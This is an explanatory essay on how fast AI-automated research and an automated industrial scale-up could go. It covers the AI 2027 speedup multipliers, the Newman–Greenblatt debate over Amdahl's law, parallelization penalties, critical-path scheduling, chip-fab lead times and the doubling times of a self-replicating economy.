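Kokotajlo and Lifland did allow for bottlenecks at the first milestone. They guessed that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but research only about 5 times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. Much of that gain would come from using chips differently. Today, if a company gave its best team all of its chips instead of a fifth, that team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or do less important work while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the same team with all the chips might go about 5 times as fast.

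A superhuman AI researcher must also complete tasks 30 times as fast as the best human, and the company must be able to run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers. That is 900 times the labor, yet the multiplier is only 25. One of their calculations goes like this:

| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times as fast | × 7 |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | × 3 |
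| All of them are as good as the best one | × 2.5 |
| They think too much alike | × 0.25 to 0.95 |
| All four together | about × 26 |

Speed adds only a factor of 7 because the supply of chips doesn't grow. Staff who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their own work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this would cut progress per hour of work to 22 percent, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. The estimate rests on informal polls, including one in which six AI safety researchers said how much a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them down. A second method, based on a survey of five current or former employees of AI companies, gave 24. A third multiplied many separate gains and gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high.

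### Newman's ten neglected activities

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that such large speedups are possible only if nearly every detail of the research gets faster. By Amdahl's formula, a 2,000-fold speedup requires an unaccelerated fraction below 0.05 percent, which is less than one hour in a working year of 2,000 hours.

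Newman thought that AI research involves far more than designing, running and analysing experiments. Companies also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and may need different experts for each field in which they want a model to improve. In the discussion below his post, he imagined 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the last ten, those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

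Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that a superhuman AI researcher, by definition, does everything the best human researchers do, including whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck. Even if it is no better than people at the last ten activities, and extra copies don't help with them at all, it still does them 30 times as fast, so the limit rises from 100 to 3,000.

Newman's 1 percent was an unaccelerated fraction, which consisted of activities that AI does too badly to be useful. In replying, Greenblatt treated the same 1 percent as a serial fraction, made up of activities that AI does well but can't divide among copies. Running copies faster helps only with the serial fraction. Newman pointed out that copies that are bad at choosing experiments will still choose badly when they run 30 times as fast.

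The figure of 3,000 is also a ceiling that the AI workforce in the forecast would not reach. If N copies each work at v times human speed, and s is the serial fraction, then Amdahl's formula becomes

speedup = v / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With a serial fraction s of 1 percent, 30 times as many researchers and 30 times the speed, the formula gives a speedup of about 700. Reaching 3,000 would take unlimited copies. Still, the formula gives a speedup of at least 30 whatever the serial fraction, because even a job that can't be divided goes 30 times as fast. This assumes the copies can do the whole job without waiting for anything else.

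Another participant wondered whether Amdahl's law could work in AI's favor. Suppose a project has 200 parallel activities, of which 199 would take people a year each and one would take them a century. An AI that was half as fast as people at the short ones and 100 times as fast at the long one would finish everything in two years. Newman answered that no single activity like this holds up human research, and asked which one the participant had in mind.

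### What each side conceded

Newman accepted that he had misunderstood the milestones. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, whereas Greenblatt expected a superhuman AI researcher to be better than people at basically everything except vision. In a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

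Newman then questioned the forecast for the time before the milestones. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at nearly everything, it should take longer to build, and the work has to start without its help. Under this broad definition, he thought the forecast's range of 1.5 to 10 years of human work between superhuman coders and superhuman researchers was unreasonably short. Amdahl's law still applies during that period because AI leaves some activities to people.

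The forecasters' later work moved in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median date for a superhuman coder at 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the earlier model. Most of the change came from modeling AI's effect on research speed differently, with smaller gains before coding is fully automated.

Greenblatt conceded that computing power could be a very important bottleneck, but he used pure mathematics to separate that bottleneck from Newman's argument. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them all at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics also consists of many different activities, so variety alone can't limit the speedup. He thought any real limit on AI research would have to come from the chips that experiments need. He also thought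 that the multipliers in *AI 2027* were too high and that its estimates of human research time were somewhat too long. On balance, he expected slower progress than the scenario describes.

Two main disagreements remain after Newman's follow-up: how fast AI will improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether research can go hundreds or thousands of times as fast while the supply of chips, human experts and real-world data hardly grows. Newman asked for a full list of the activities involved in building a model. Epoch AI's later list of research tasks partly met this request.

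### Choosing better experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that AI could get past Amdahl's limit without running faster, by reducing the number of experiments needed. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed this up. Amdahl's formula limits the overall speedup to 2, but an AI that chose much better experiments could exceed this because the laboratory would need fewer of them.

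For example, a team might need 20 experiments to reach a goal, each taking a day to plan and a day to run, or 40 days in all. With instant planning, the project takes 20 days. If choosing experiments better also cuts the number needed to five, the project takes five days, a speedup of 8. This doesn't contradict Amdahl's law, which assumes the job stays the same.

Newman objected that AI research has many parts that better experiments don't replace. If the same project also needed four days of data cleaning, it would go from 44 days to 9, a speedup of 4.9, and choosing experiments better could never raise the speedup above 11. He also expected good judgement about experiments to arrive well after the ability to carry them out, so laboratories wouldn't have it when they first needed it.

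The highest multipliers depend almost entirely on this kind of judgement. Between the multipliers of 25 and 2,000, the forecast adds nothing for greater speed or more copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best person there instead of the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which a factor of 3.25 came from better research taste. By the forecast's definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. That gives 3.25 squared, or about 10, and raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A rougher guess multiplies this by 8 for full superintelligence, which gives 2,000.

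Greenblatt thought an even larger gain from better judgement was reasonable. He guessed that the median employee of an AI company is 10 times worse than the best at getting results from a given amount of computing power, so two more gaps of that size above the best employee would give a factor of 100. There is little evidence for either extrapolation. The survey only compares humans with each other, and nobody has measured how much the choice of experiments can improve beyond what the best human would choose.

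### Fewer copies at higher speed

A company with a fixed amount of AI labor can often choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. If λ is the parallelization penalty, the exponent that says how much extra researchers help, then N copies working at v times human speed make progress at a pace of

v × N^λ

relative to one human researcher. The speed has no exponent because a faster researcher doesn't have to coordinate with anyone new or risk repeating a colleague's work. The table divides 900 researchers' worth of labor in three ways and leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments.

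| Copies | Speed of each | Pace with λ = 0.5 | Pace with λ = 0.3 | Amdahl's law, serial fraction 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 30 | 7.7 | 90 |
| 30 | 30 | 164 | 83 | 698 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The heavier the penalty for parallel work (the lower λ is), the more a laboratory gains by running fewer, faster copies. With λ at 0.5, 30 fast copies are 5.5 times as productive as 900 slow ones, and with λ at 0.3 they are 11 times as productive.

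Tom Davidson made this point when a reviewer said his earlier model of AI progress made the penalty too light. He replied that a heavier penalty would make the jump in research larger when AI takes over, since the laboratory could run fewer copies much faster. This is right if the laboratory runs fewer copies than it had human researchers. Replacing 1,000 people with 100 copies at 100 times human speed raises the pace 32-fold with λ at 0.5 and 50-fold with the heavier penalty of λ at 0.3. With 10,000 copies at the same speed, the heavier penalty lowers the gain from 316-fold to 200-fold.

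Making each copy faster usually reduces the total work a laboratory gets from its chips. By the same formula, doubling the speed of every copy is worthwhile if it cuts the number of copies by less than a factor of 4 when λ is 0.5, or less than about 10 when λ is 0.3. A laboratory that believed the penalty was heavy should therefore be willing to give up many copies for speed.

### What sets the speed of a copy

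More chips can make each token quicker to calculate, but a language model still has to finish one token before it can start the next. Operators usually serve many copies on the same chips at once, which produces more tokens in total but makes each copy slower.

Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that a leading company would have computing power equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. They thought the company could use 5 percent of it to run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens per second each. It might also run a smaller number at up to 2,000 tokens per second on specialised chips such as those from Cerebras. They made these guesses about future models and hardware in 2025.

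A person speaking at an ordinary pace produces roughly 3 tokens per second, so 400 tokens per second is more than 100 times as fast. But the forecast assumes that tasks get done only 30 times as fast, and it treats the 200,000 copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents. One agent may use several copies at once, such as to try a step in different ways and keep the best result. A model may also write far more words than a person would need for the same problem. Tokens per second is therefore a poor measure of serial speed, which depends on how soon the finished work is ready.

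An agent also spends time waiting for the programs it runs. If it spends 40 minutes writing code and 20 minutes waiting for tests, doubling its writing speed cuts the total from 60 minutes to 40. Infinitely fast writing would still leave the 20 minutes of waiting, for a speedup of 3. Amdahl's law therefore limits a single copy just as it limits a team. The forecast's thirtyfold speed excludes waiting for experiments, so real projects would speed up by less.

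### Would a slower company fall far behind?

People find it hard to imagine a company whose staff think 50 times as fast, so *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* examines how badly a company would do if its staff had much less time than they have now. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
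|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at today's leading companies | Similar to those companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Each does 50 years of work in a calendar year, so the chips seem 50 times slower to them. Working round the clock accounts for about a factor of 3 of that speed.

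The essay estimates that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match all of SlowCorp's work. If removing that much labor slows research at least tenfold, adding a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and the essay's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-fold speedup. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do terribly but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be right at the point where extra labor stops helping.

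The comparison allows for a parallelization penalty that gets worse as the workforce grows. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. If λ is 0.7 for the fivefold difference and 0.3 for the 50-fold difference, each changes the pace by a factor of about 3.

One reason to doubt the symmetry is that people given only a week to do research would spend much of it getting started. The essay grants this and suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks. Another reason is that SlowCorp loses its best researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp gets many more people at a level NormalCorp already has. If a few excellent people make most of the important decisions, losing them could hurt far more than adding others like them would help.

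Another objection is that companies adapt to the balance of staff and chips they have. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher and can't complete an ordinary large training run in its single week. One commenter argued that a company that had always faced those conditions would have developed much more automated methods and shorter training runs. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than a company that faced them without warning. On that view, part of the tenfold estimate comes from poor preparation, and that part gives no reason to expect a matching gain for AutomatedCorp.

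Companies may also now use staff and chips in roughly the right proportions, so that a shortage of either would hurt more than a surplus would help. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water adds little. The essay argues that today's proportions can't be special, because AI researchers have coped with a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power since 2012. A critic replied that the largest models grew as well, so the number of experiments near full size may hardly have changed. If those are the experiments that matter, the history is little guide to what happens when the number of staff grows faster than the supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well labor replaces computing power differ for the same reason.

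Jonathan Mann, a commenter on the AI Futures Project blog, found the comparison helpful but still expected strongly diminishing returns, because discoveries often wait for a new concept that many people working in parallel can't easily supply. His argument applies more to AutomatedCorp's larger staff than to its speed. With λ at 0.4, having 50 times as many staff helps only about as much as making the existing staff 5 times as fast. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from its fiftyfold speed, and a researcher who thinks faster should also reach a new concept sooner, unless an experiment is needed to suggest it.

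The essay also sets aside one advantage AutomatedCorp seems to have. With 50 years available, it could spend five years on a single training run using 50,000 chips. In reality the company has only a tenth of a calendar year for that run, so it would need 2.5 million chips at once and a training method that could use them. The thought experiment therefore ignores the serial steps inside a training run, even though faster thinking doesn't shorten them.

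### Waiting at thirty times human speed

A researcher who works 30 times as fast as a person could do a month's worth of human thinking during a one-day experiment, and more than seven years' worth during a three-month training run. Some of that time would be useful for planning or for other projects, but the results would arrive on the same date.

Suppose a tenth of a project's original time goes to waiting for experiments and the rest to thinking. Making the thinking 30 times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 7.7. Making it 300 times as fast raises the factor to 9.7, and no amount of faster thinking can raise it above 10. After the thirtyfold gain, shortening the experiments matters much more than thinking faster.

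Faster copies can help get round the limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that companies often leave even medium-sized experiments running overnight with nobody watching. AI researchers could stop a failed run within minutes, check the code for errors beforehand and design smaller tests. They could also favor kinds of research that need few experiments. A commenter on Newman's post compared this to building aeroplanes, which took people far less time than evolution takes because they never considered methods that need millions of years. Newman doubted that better algorithms found in small, quick experiments would be enough, since they might improve some aspects of a model but not others.

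AI Futures Project expects further coding automation to matter less and less as a company runs short of computing power for experiments. In the fastest scenarios of its 2025 model, research accelerates because AI gets better at learning from each experiment.

More chips would relax that limit, but they need buildings and power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to construct. The Colossus supercomputer took only 122 days, but even in that time, a copy that works 30 times as fast as a person would do about ten years of thinking.

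## Which steps of an industrial scale-up cannot be split?

For chips, data centres and power plants, spending more or building differently can often shorten a project's critical path, its longest chain of dependent jobs. Many of the longest waits come from rules and shortages rather than the work itself.

### The price of an earlier finish

Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described a method they developed for the chemical company DuPont. The planner lists every job and asks what must come just before it, what must come just after and what can happen at the same time. Working forward from the start gives each job's earliest possible date, and working backward from the finish gives its latest. Jobs with no slack between these dates are critical, meaning a delay to any of them delays the project.

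Each job also has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, which is the shortest possible. The planner shortens the critical jobs where saving time costs least, checks whether another chain of jobs has become critical, and repeats.

Suppose a company is building a small factory. The foundations take 6 weeks and the building on top of them takes 5. Delivery of the machines takes 8 weeks and happens during construction. Installing the machines takes 3 weeks and needs both the building and the machines, so the project takes 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 weeks. The company could shorten the foundations by up to two weeks at $20,000 a week, the building by up to two at $30,000, delivery by up to two at $50,000, and installation by one at $60,000.

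| Length of project | What the company shortens | Cost per week saved |
|---|---|---|
| From 14 weeks to 12 | Foundations | $20,000 |
| From 12 to 11 | Building | $30,000 |
| From 11 to 10 | Installation | $60,000 |
| From 10 to 9 | Building and delivery together | $80,000 |

Saving the last week costs four times as much as saving the first, and no amount of spending can shorten the project to less than nine weeks. Rushing every job to its limit would cost $260,000 instead of $210,000 and save no more time, because the machines would arrive a week before the building was ready.

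Kelley and Walker first tested the method on plans for a $10 million chemical plant with 393 jobs, of which only about 10 percent were critical. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the authorised one at no extra cost, though padding or rough estimates in the original may explain that gain. Cutting another two months would have added only 1 percent to direct costs. These savings were predictions, because DuPont did not use the schedules to run the project. The test also identified seven critical deliveries, three of which the ordinary scheduling group had missed.

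A later test took place at DuPont's Louisville plant, where most maintenance had to wait until production stopped because the plant made an explosive chemical. Better planning cut the average shutdown from 125 hours to 93, and Kelley and Walker expected faster work on the critical jobs to cut it to 78.

Some waits come from a shortage of workers, and others from a physical process. In one example, a schedule needed 27 mechanics but only 8 were available, and fitting the work to those 8 made the critical path about 20 percent longer. More mechanics would have removed that wait. Adding workers doesn't make concrete set faster, but builders can shorten the wait by choosing a quick-setting kind.

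### Why haste costs more than in proportion

Halving the time a job takes usually requires more than twice the effort. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, call this effect time-compression diseconomies and use it to explain why companies can't quickly copy a rival's strengths. A student probably learns less in a one-year business course than in a two-year course, even if every input except time is doubled. Crash research programmes also tend to achieve less than programmes that spend the same money over a longer period.

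The cause is diminishing returns to effort within a fixed period, and *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* derives the rising cost of speed from this assumption. The parallelization penalty λ gives a simple version. If N workers make progress N^λ times as fast as one, finishing s times sooner multiplies the total labor by

s^(1/λ − 1)

If λ is 0.5, finishing in half the time takes four times the staff and twice the total labor. If λ is 0.3, it takes about ten times the staff and five times the total labor. Cheap robots would make the extra labor much easier to afford.

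Some waits cannot be shortened with any amount of money. In a story told by Dierickx and Cool, an American asks an English lord how to grow a lawn like his, and the lord recommends good soil, seed, watering and mowing, kept up for five centuries. Companies can sometimes avoid such a wait by changing the product. Canon designed copiers that needed less service, so it did not need to match Xerox's large network of repair staff.

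### From a building permit to a running chip

New capacity for AI chips requires a chip factory, or fab, and somewhere to run the chips. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first fab in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. The times below are rough, and several steps can overlap.

| Step | Rough time | Main cause of the wait |
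|---|---|---|
| Permits | Months to years | Procedure |
| Building the fab | About two years | Building method, with some physics |
| Getting lithography machines | A year or more | Queue |
| Qualification and yield learning | Several months to more than a year | Physics and procedure |
| Processing a wafer | About three months | Physics and queues |
| Building a data centre | One to three years | Building method and queues |
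| Connecting it to the grid | Often several years | Queue and procedure |

Governments can shorten the permit stage by changing the rules. A US law enacted in October 2024, for example, exempted many subsidised chip projects from federal environmental review. There may have been good reasons for the review, but making chips does not require it to take a particular number of months.

How long construction takes depends heavily on how people organise it. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, notes that most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could build factories in three to six months. A chip fab is harder to build than a car factory because it needs extremely clean air and very stable floors.

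Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips. A buyer who pays more may move up its queue, but another buyer then waits longer. Shortening the wait for everyone requires ASML and its suppliers to produce more, and their factories and specialist tools take time to build.

Wafer processing has a firmer physical minimum time. The fab builds each chip in layers, and every layer has to go through several steps before the next can begin. Still, wafers spend part of their three months waiting for a free machine. Fabs can let urgent wafers jump these queues, but this delays the others.

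Engineers at a new fab must also learn to make working chips. They find the cause of a defect, change the process and check whether the yield, the share of chips that work, has improved. If each round needs a finished wafer and builds on the last round's results, four rounds take about a year, however many wafers go into each. Engineers can shorten the rounds by inspecting wafers partway through or running only the steps they want to test. In qualification, a common reliability test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That duration is a standard people chose, although physics determines how fast the chips age.

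Before a large data centre can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study whether the lines can carry the load, and sometimes has to build new ones. Developers may avoid part of that wait by generating their own power. The Colossus supercomputer, for example, which started in an existing factory building, relied partly on gas turbines at the site.

Suppose a company starts planning a fab and a data centre on the same day. In this invented schedule, permits take 6 months, building the fab 24, installing its machines 9, qualification and yield learning 9, making the wafers 3, and packaging the chips and installing them in servers 2. Done one after another, these steps take 53 months. Lithography machines ordered on the first day arrive in month 18, a year before the fab needs them, and the grid connection is ready in month 48.

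Now suppose the government waives the permits and robots build the fab in 12 months, saving 18 months on those two steps. The building is then finished before the lithography machines arrive, so the chips are ready in month 41. They still can't run until the grid connection is ready in month 48, so the first computing starts only five months sooner.

A developer can buy chips from existing fabs, so most data centres don't have to wait for a new fab. The longer chain, which includes building a fab, matters when demand exceeds the capacity of existing fabs.

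### Liberty ships

American shipyards in the Second World War showed that much of a construction sequence can depend on the building method. Liberty ships were plain cargo ships that the United States built in large numbers to replace ships sunk by submarines. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took about 150 days in 1941 from keel laying to launch, and 244 days to delivery. Within about two years, the average time to delivery had fallen to roughly six weeks. The *Robert E. Peary* spent less than five days on its slipway in November 1942, partly as a publicity effort.

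A slipway is the sloping berth where workers assemble a hull before launching it. Traditional shipbuilders did much of their work there, piece by piece, and only one hull could occupy the berth at a time. The wartime yards used welding and prefabrication to move much of this work elsewhere. Crews built large sections of several ships at once, then cranes lifted the sections onto the slipway for joining.

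This increased throughput as well as reducing latency. A slipway can launch at most two or three ships a year if each hull occupies it for 150 days, but twelve if each occupies it for 30.

The total work shrank much less than the time on the slipway. Labor per ship fell by roughly half over the programme, and the *Peary*'s five days don't include the time workers had already spent preparing its sections. Workers still had to roll the steel and build the engine before the ship could sail. The planners had chosen an old-fashioned steam engine partly because warships needed the available turbines, so they avoided waiting for turbines but accepted a slower ship. At a Liberty ship's speed of about 11 knots, the crossing from New York to Liverpool takes more than 11 days, however quickly the yard built the ship.

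Some early welded hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. Engineers traced the failures to steel that became brittle in the cold and to stress around hatch corners. Welding had made the hull one continuous piece of metal, so a crack could run from plate to plate.

The *Patrick Henry*'s five months on the slipway depended on how the ship was built, just as the housekeeping that Amdahl measured depended on how the computing was done. Data-centre builders already use prefabrication too, by having suppliers assemble power and cooling equipment in factories before delivery.

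### Ten factories at once

Building many factories side by side increases output but doesn't make the first output arrive sooner, which is the industrial version of Gustafson's scaled speedup. If a company starts ten of the fabs in the invented schedule on the same day, it gets ten times as many chips from month 53 and none before then.

A shared shortage can make even that too optimistic. If the lithography supplier can equip only two new fabs a year, the last of the ten gets its machines in the fifth year. The fabs don't depend on each other technically, but they compete for machines. Starting more projects may therefore delay some of them, even if each has all the workers it needs.

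Ten fabs could also learn faster together by testing independent changes to the process and sharing the results.

### Factories that build more factories

Lead times matter more when an industry reinvests its output to build more of itself. Let T be the payback time, which is how long a factory takes to produce enough to pay for another one, and let L be the lead time between committing those resources and opening the new factory. If K(t) is the number of factories working at time t, new ones open at a rate of

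K′(t) = K(t − L) / T

because the factories opening today were paid for out of production L years ago. If the industry grows at a steady rate g, then K(t − L) is e^(−gL) times K(t), so

g = e^(−gL) / T

Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, derives the same equation, with an extra term for equipment wearing out, from the mathematics demographers use for births. A factory can't be used to build others until it opens, just as people can't have children until they're old enough.

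The doubling time is 0.693/g. In years, it is:

| Lead time L | T = 1 year | T = 0.1 years | T = 0.01 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 3 months | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Making factories a hundred times as productive makes the industry double a hundred times as fast if there is no lead time, but with a one-year lead time it shortens the doubling time only sixfold, from 1.2 years to 0.2. After the first tenfold gain in productivity, cutting the lead time from a year to three months speeds up growth slightly more than another tenfold gain would.

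The industry can double in less time than it takes to build one factory, because each working factory starts many others. With T at 0.1 years and a one-year lead time, more than four-fifths of the factories the industry has paid for are still under construction. This rapid growth can't begin until the first factories open, so a new industry still has to wait the full lead time.

Mercure uses the equation to distinguish products such as cars, where the speed of reinvestment limits growth, from power plants and other large systems, where construction time can be the main limit. His rule of thumb for the second case is a growth rate of about 1/L, which means a doubling time of about 0.7 years when L is a year. In the full equation, growth can go well above 1/L when payback is very short, though each further cut in payback time helps less.

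### How fast could an automated economy double?

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the number of robots could double within months if factory construction isn't the bottleneck. It treats this as a soft lower bound on the pace, since outside investors would probably add money to what the robots earned. It also notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours. This shows that physics allows very fast self-replication, but robots, unlike duckweed, need a chip industry to reproduce.

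In one of Binder's examples, a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock at tasks that would cost $30 an hour in wages, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. With this payback time as T, the lead-time formula gives a doubling time of about four weeks with no lead time, three months with a six-month lead time and five months with a one-year lead time.

That calculation assumes the money from robot labor can always buy more robots, but robots also need steel, electricity, machine tools and buildings. As robots became common, their labor would presumably earn less. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* deals with this by using US government tables that record what 398 industries buy from one another and what machines and buildings they own. Binder adds industries for robots and computing, assumes that they replace all human labor, and calculates how fast the whole system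 could reproduce itself without any other new technology.

The results depend on how many hours factories run and how much of their output people consume. They account for more expensive mining and for average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

| How factories run | Doubling time, everything reinvested | Doubling time, part of output consumed |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as US plants could in an emergency | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
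| 168 hours a week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

These lags don't change the answer much, because the payback time for the economy as a whole is far longer than six weeks. Without costlier mining or lags, the emergency case grows at a rate of 0.788 a year, which means a payback time of about 15 months. The two kinds of capital are roughly equal in value, so the average lag is about three and a half months. With these figures, the lead-time formula gives a growth rate of 0.65. Binder's rate is 0.59, and costlier mining probably explains much of the difference. Even a two-year lag on everything would give a doubling time of about 1.9 years.

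Binder counts only about half of a building's construction time as lag, because the builders spread their payments over that time. His six-month lag therefore corresponds to buildings that take about a year to build.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which investment responds gradually to savings instead of arriving after a fixed time. When the typical delay equals the payback time, growth falls to about 62 percent of what it would be without delay, compared with 57 percent under the fixed-lead-time formula. The paper takes the payback time to be about 18 months and concludes that delays have a substantial effect only if they are much longer than that. A fall of around 40 percent is large by ordinary standards, but the economy would still double in under two years.

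### The first doubling

An economy built for self-replication would consist mostly of heavy industry, with far more machinery and metal production than today's. It would take time to build. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models a small automated sector that reinvests all its output and also receives a share of the existing economy's income. This outside income can make the sector large sooner, but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

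If f is the share of existing output invested each year, κ is the capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year, and g is the automated sector's growth rate, then its output matches that of the existing economy after

time = ln(1 + gκ/f) / g

Suppose κ is $2 and g is 0.59, as in the emergency case. The wait is about 5.4 years if 5 percent of existing output is invested each year, 4.3 years at 10 percent and 3.3 years at 20 percent. Each doubling of investment saves about one year and can never save more than the sector's doubling time, because the sector would double through its own growth in that time.

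*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) presents a more detailed simulation, in which total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The familiar estimate of roughly a year per doubling therefore applies to a later stage, after the economy has reorganized around building more machines.

Some tasks might also still need people. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This is the limit Amdahl's law gives, assuming workers freed from the other tasks move into the ones that still need people. But adding workers wouldn't shorten a 1,000-hour reliability test.

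He expects regulation to slow the build-up but not stop it, since projects can move to places with looser rules and the profits would be enormous. This argument is most convincing for procedural delays such as permits. Moving a fab to another country doesn't shorten the worldwide queue for lithography machines or the time it takes to process a wafer.

### Would chips hold everything up?

A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year could be difficult with present technology and might become the main bottleneck after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so such an economy could make up for their long lead times by building a larger chip industry. Another commenter suggested that extreme-ultraviolet machines might be hard to multiply, but that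 less advanced chips were not.

A step that makes up a small share of the cost can still delay a scale-up. In Kelley and Walker's chemical plant, jobs cost between $50 and $50,000, and a cheap job on the critical path could delay the project as much as an expensive one. But Binder's answer works if the economy can start building chip factories early enough. With growth at 0.59 a year and a lead time of three and a half years, construction of the factories opening today would have begun when the economy was about an eighth of its present size. Planning that far ahead is expensive relative to the chip industry's size, but a large economy could afford it.

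A shortage of advanced chips seems most likely in the first years of the boom, when the fabs about to open are those that companies planned when they expected slower growth. It might be avoided if existing fabs can switch from making other products, or if AI systems can run on fewer or less advanced chips. Binder assumes that AI needs about as much computing power as the human brain is estimated to use. He accepts that a requirement 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expects efficiency gains to reduce that requirement before long.

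The calculations also assume that the research needed for capable AI and robots has already succeeded. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about them. A person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the calculations showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was.
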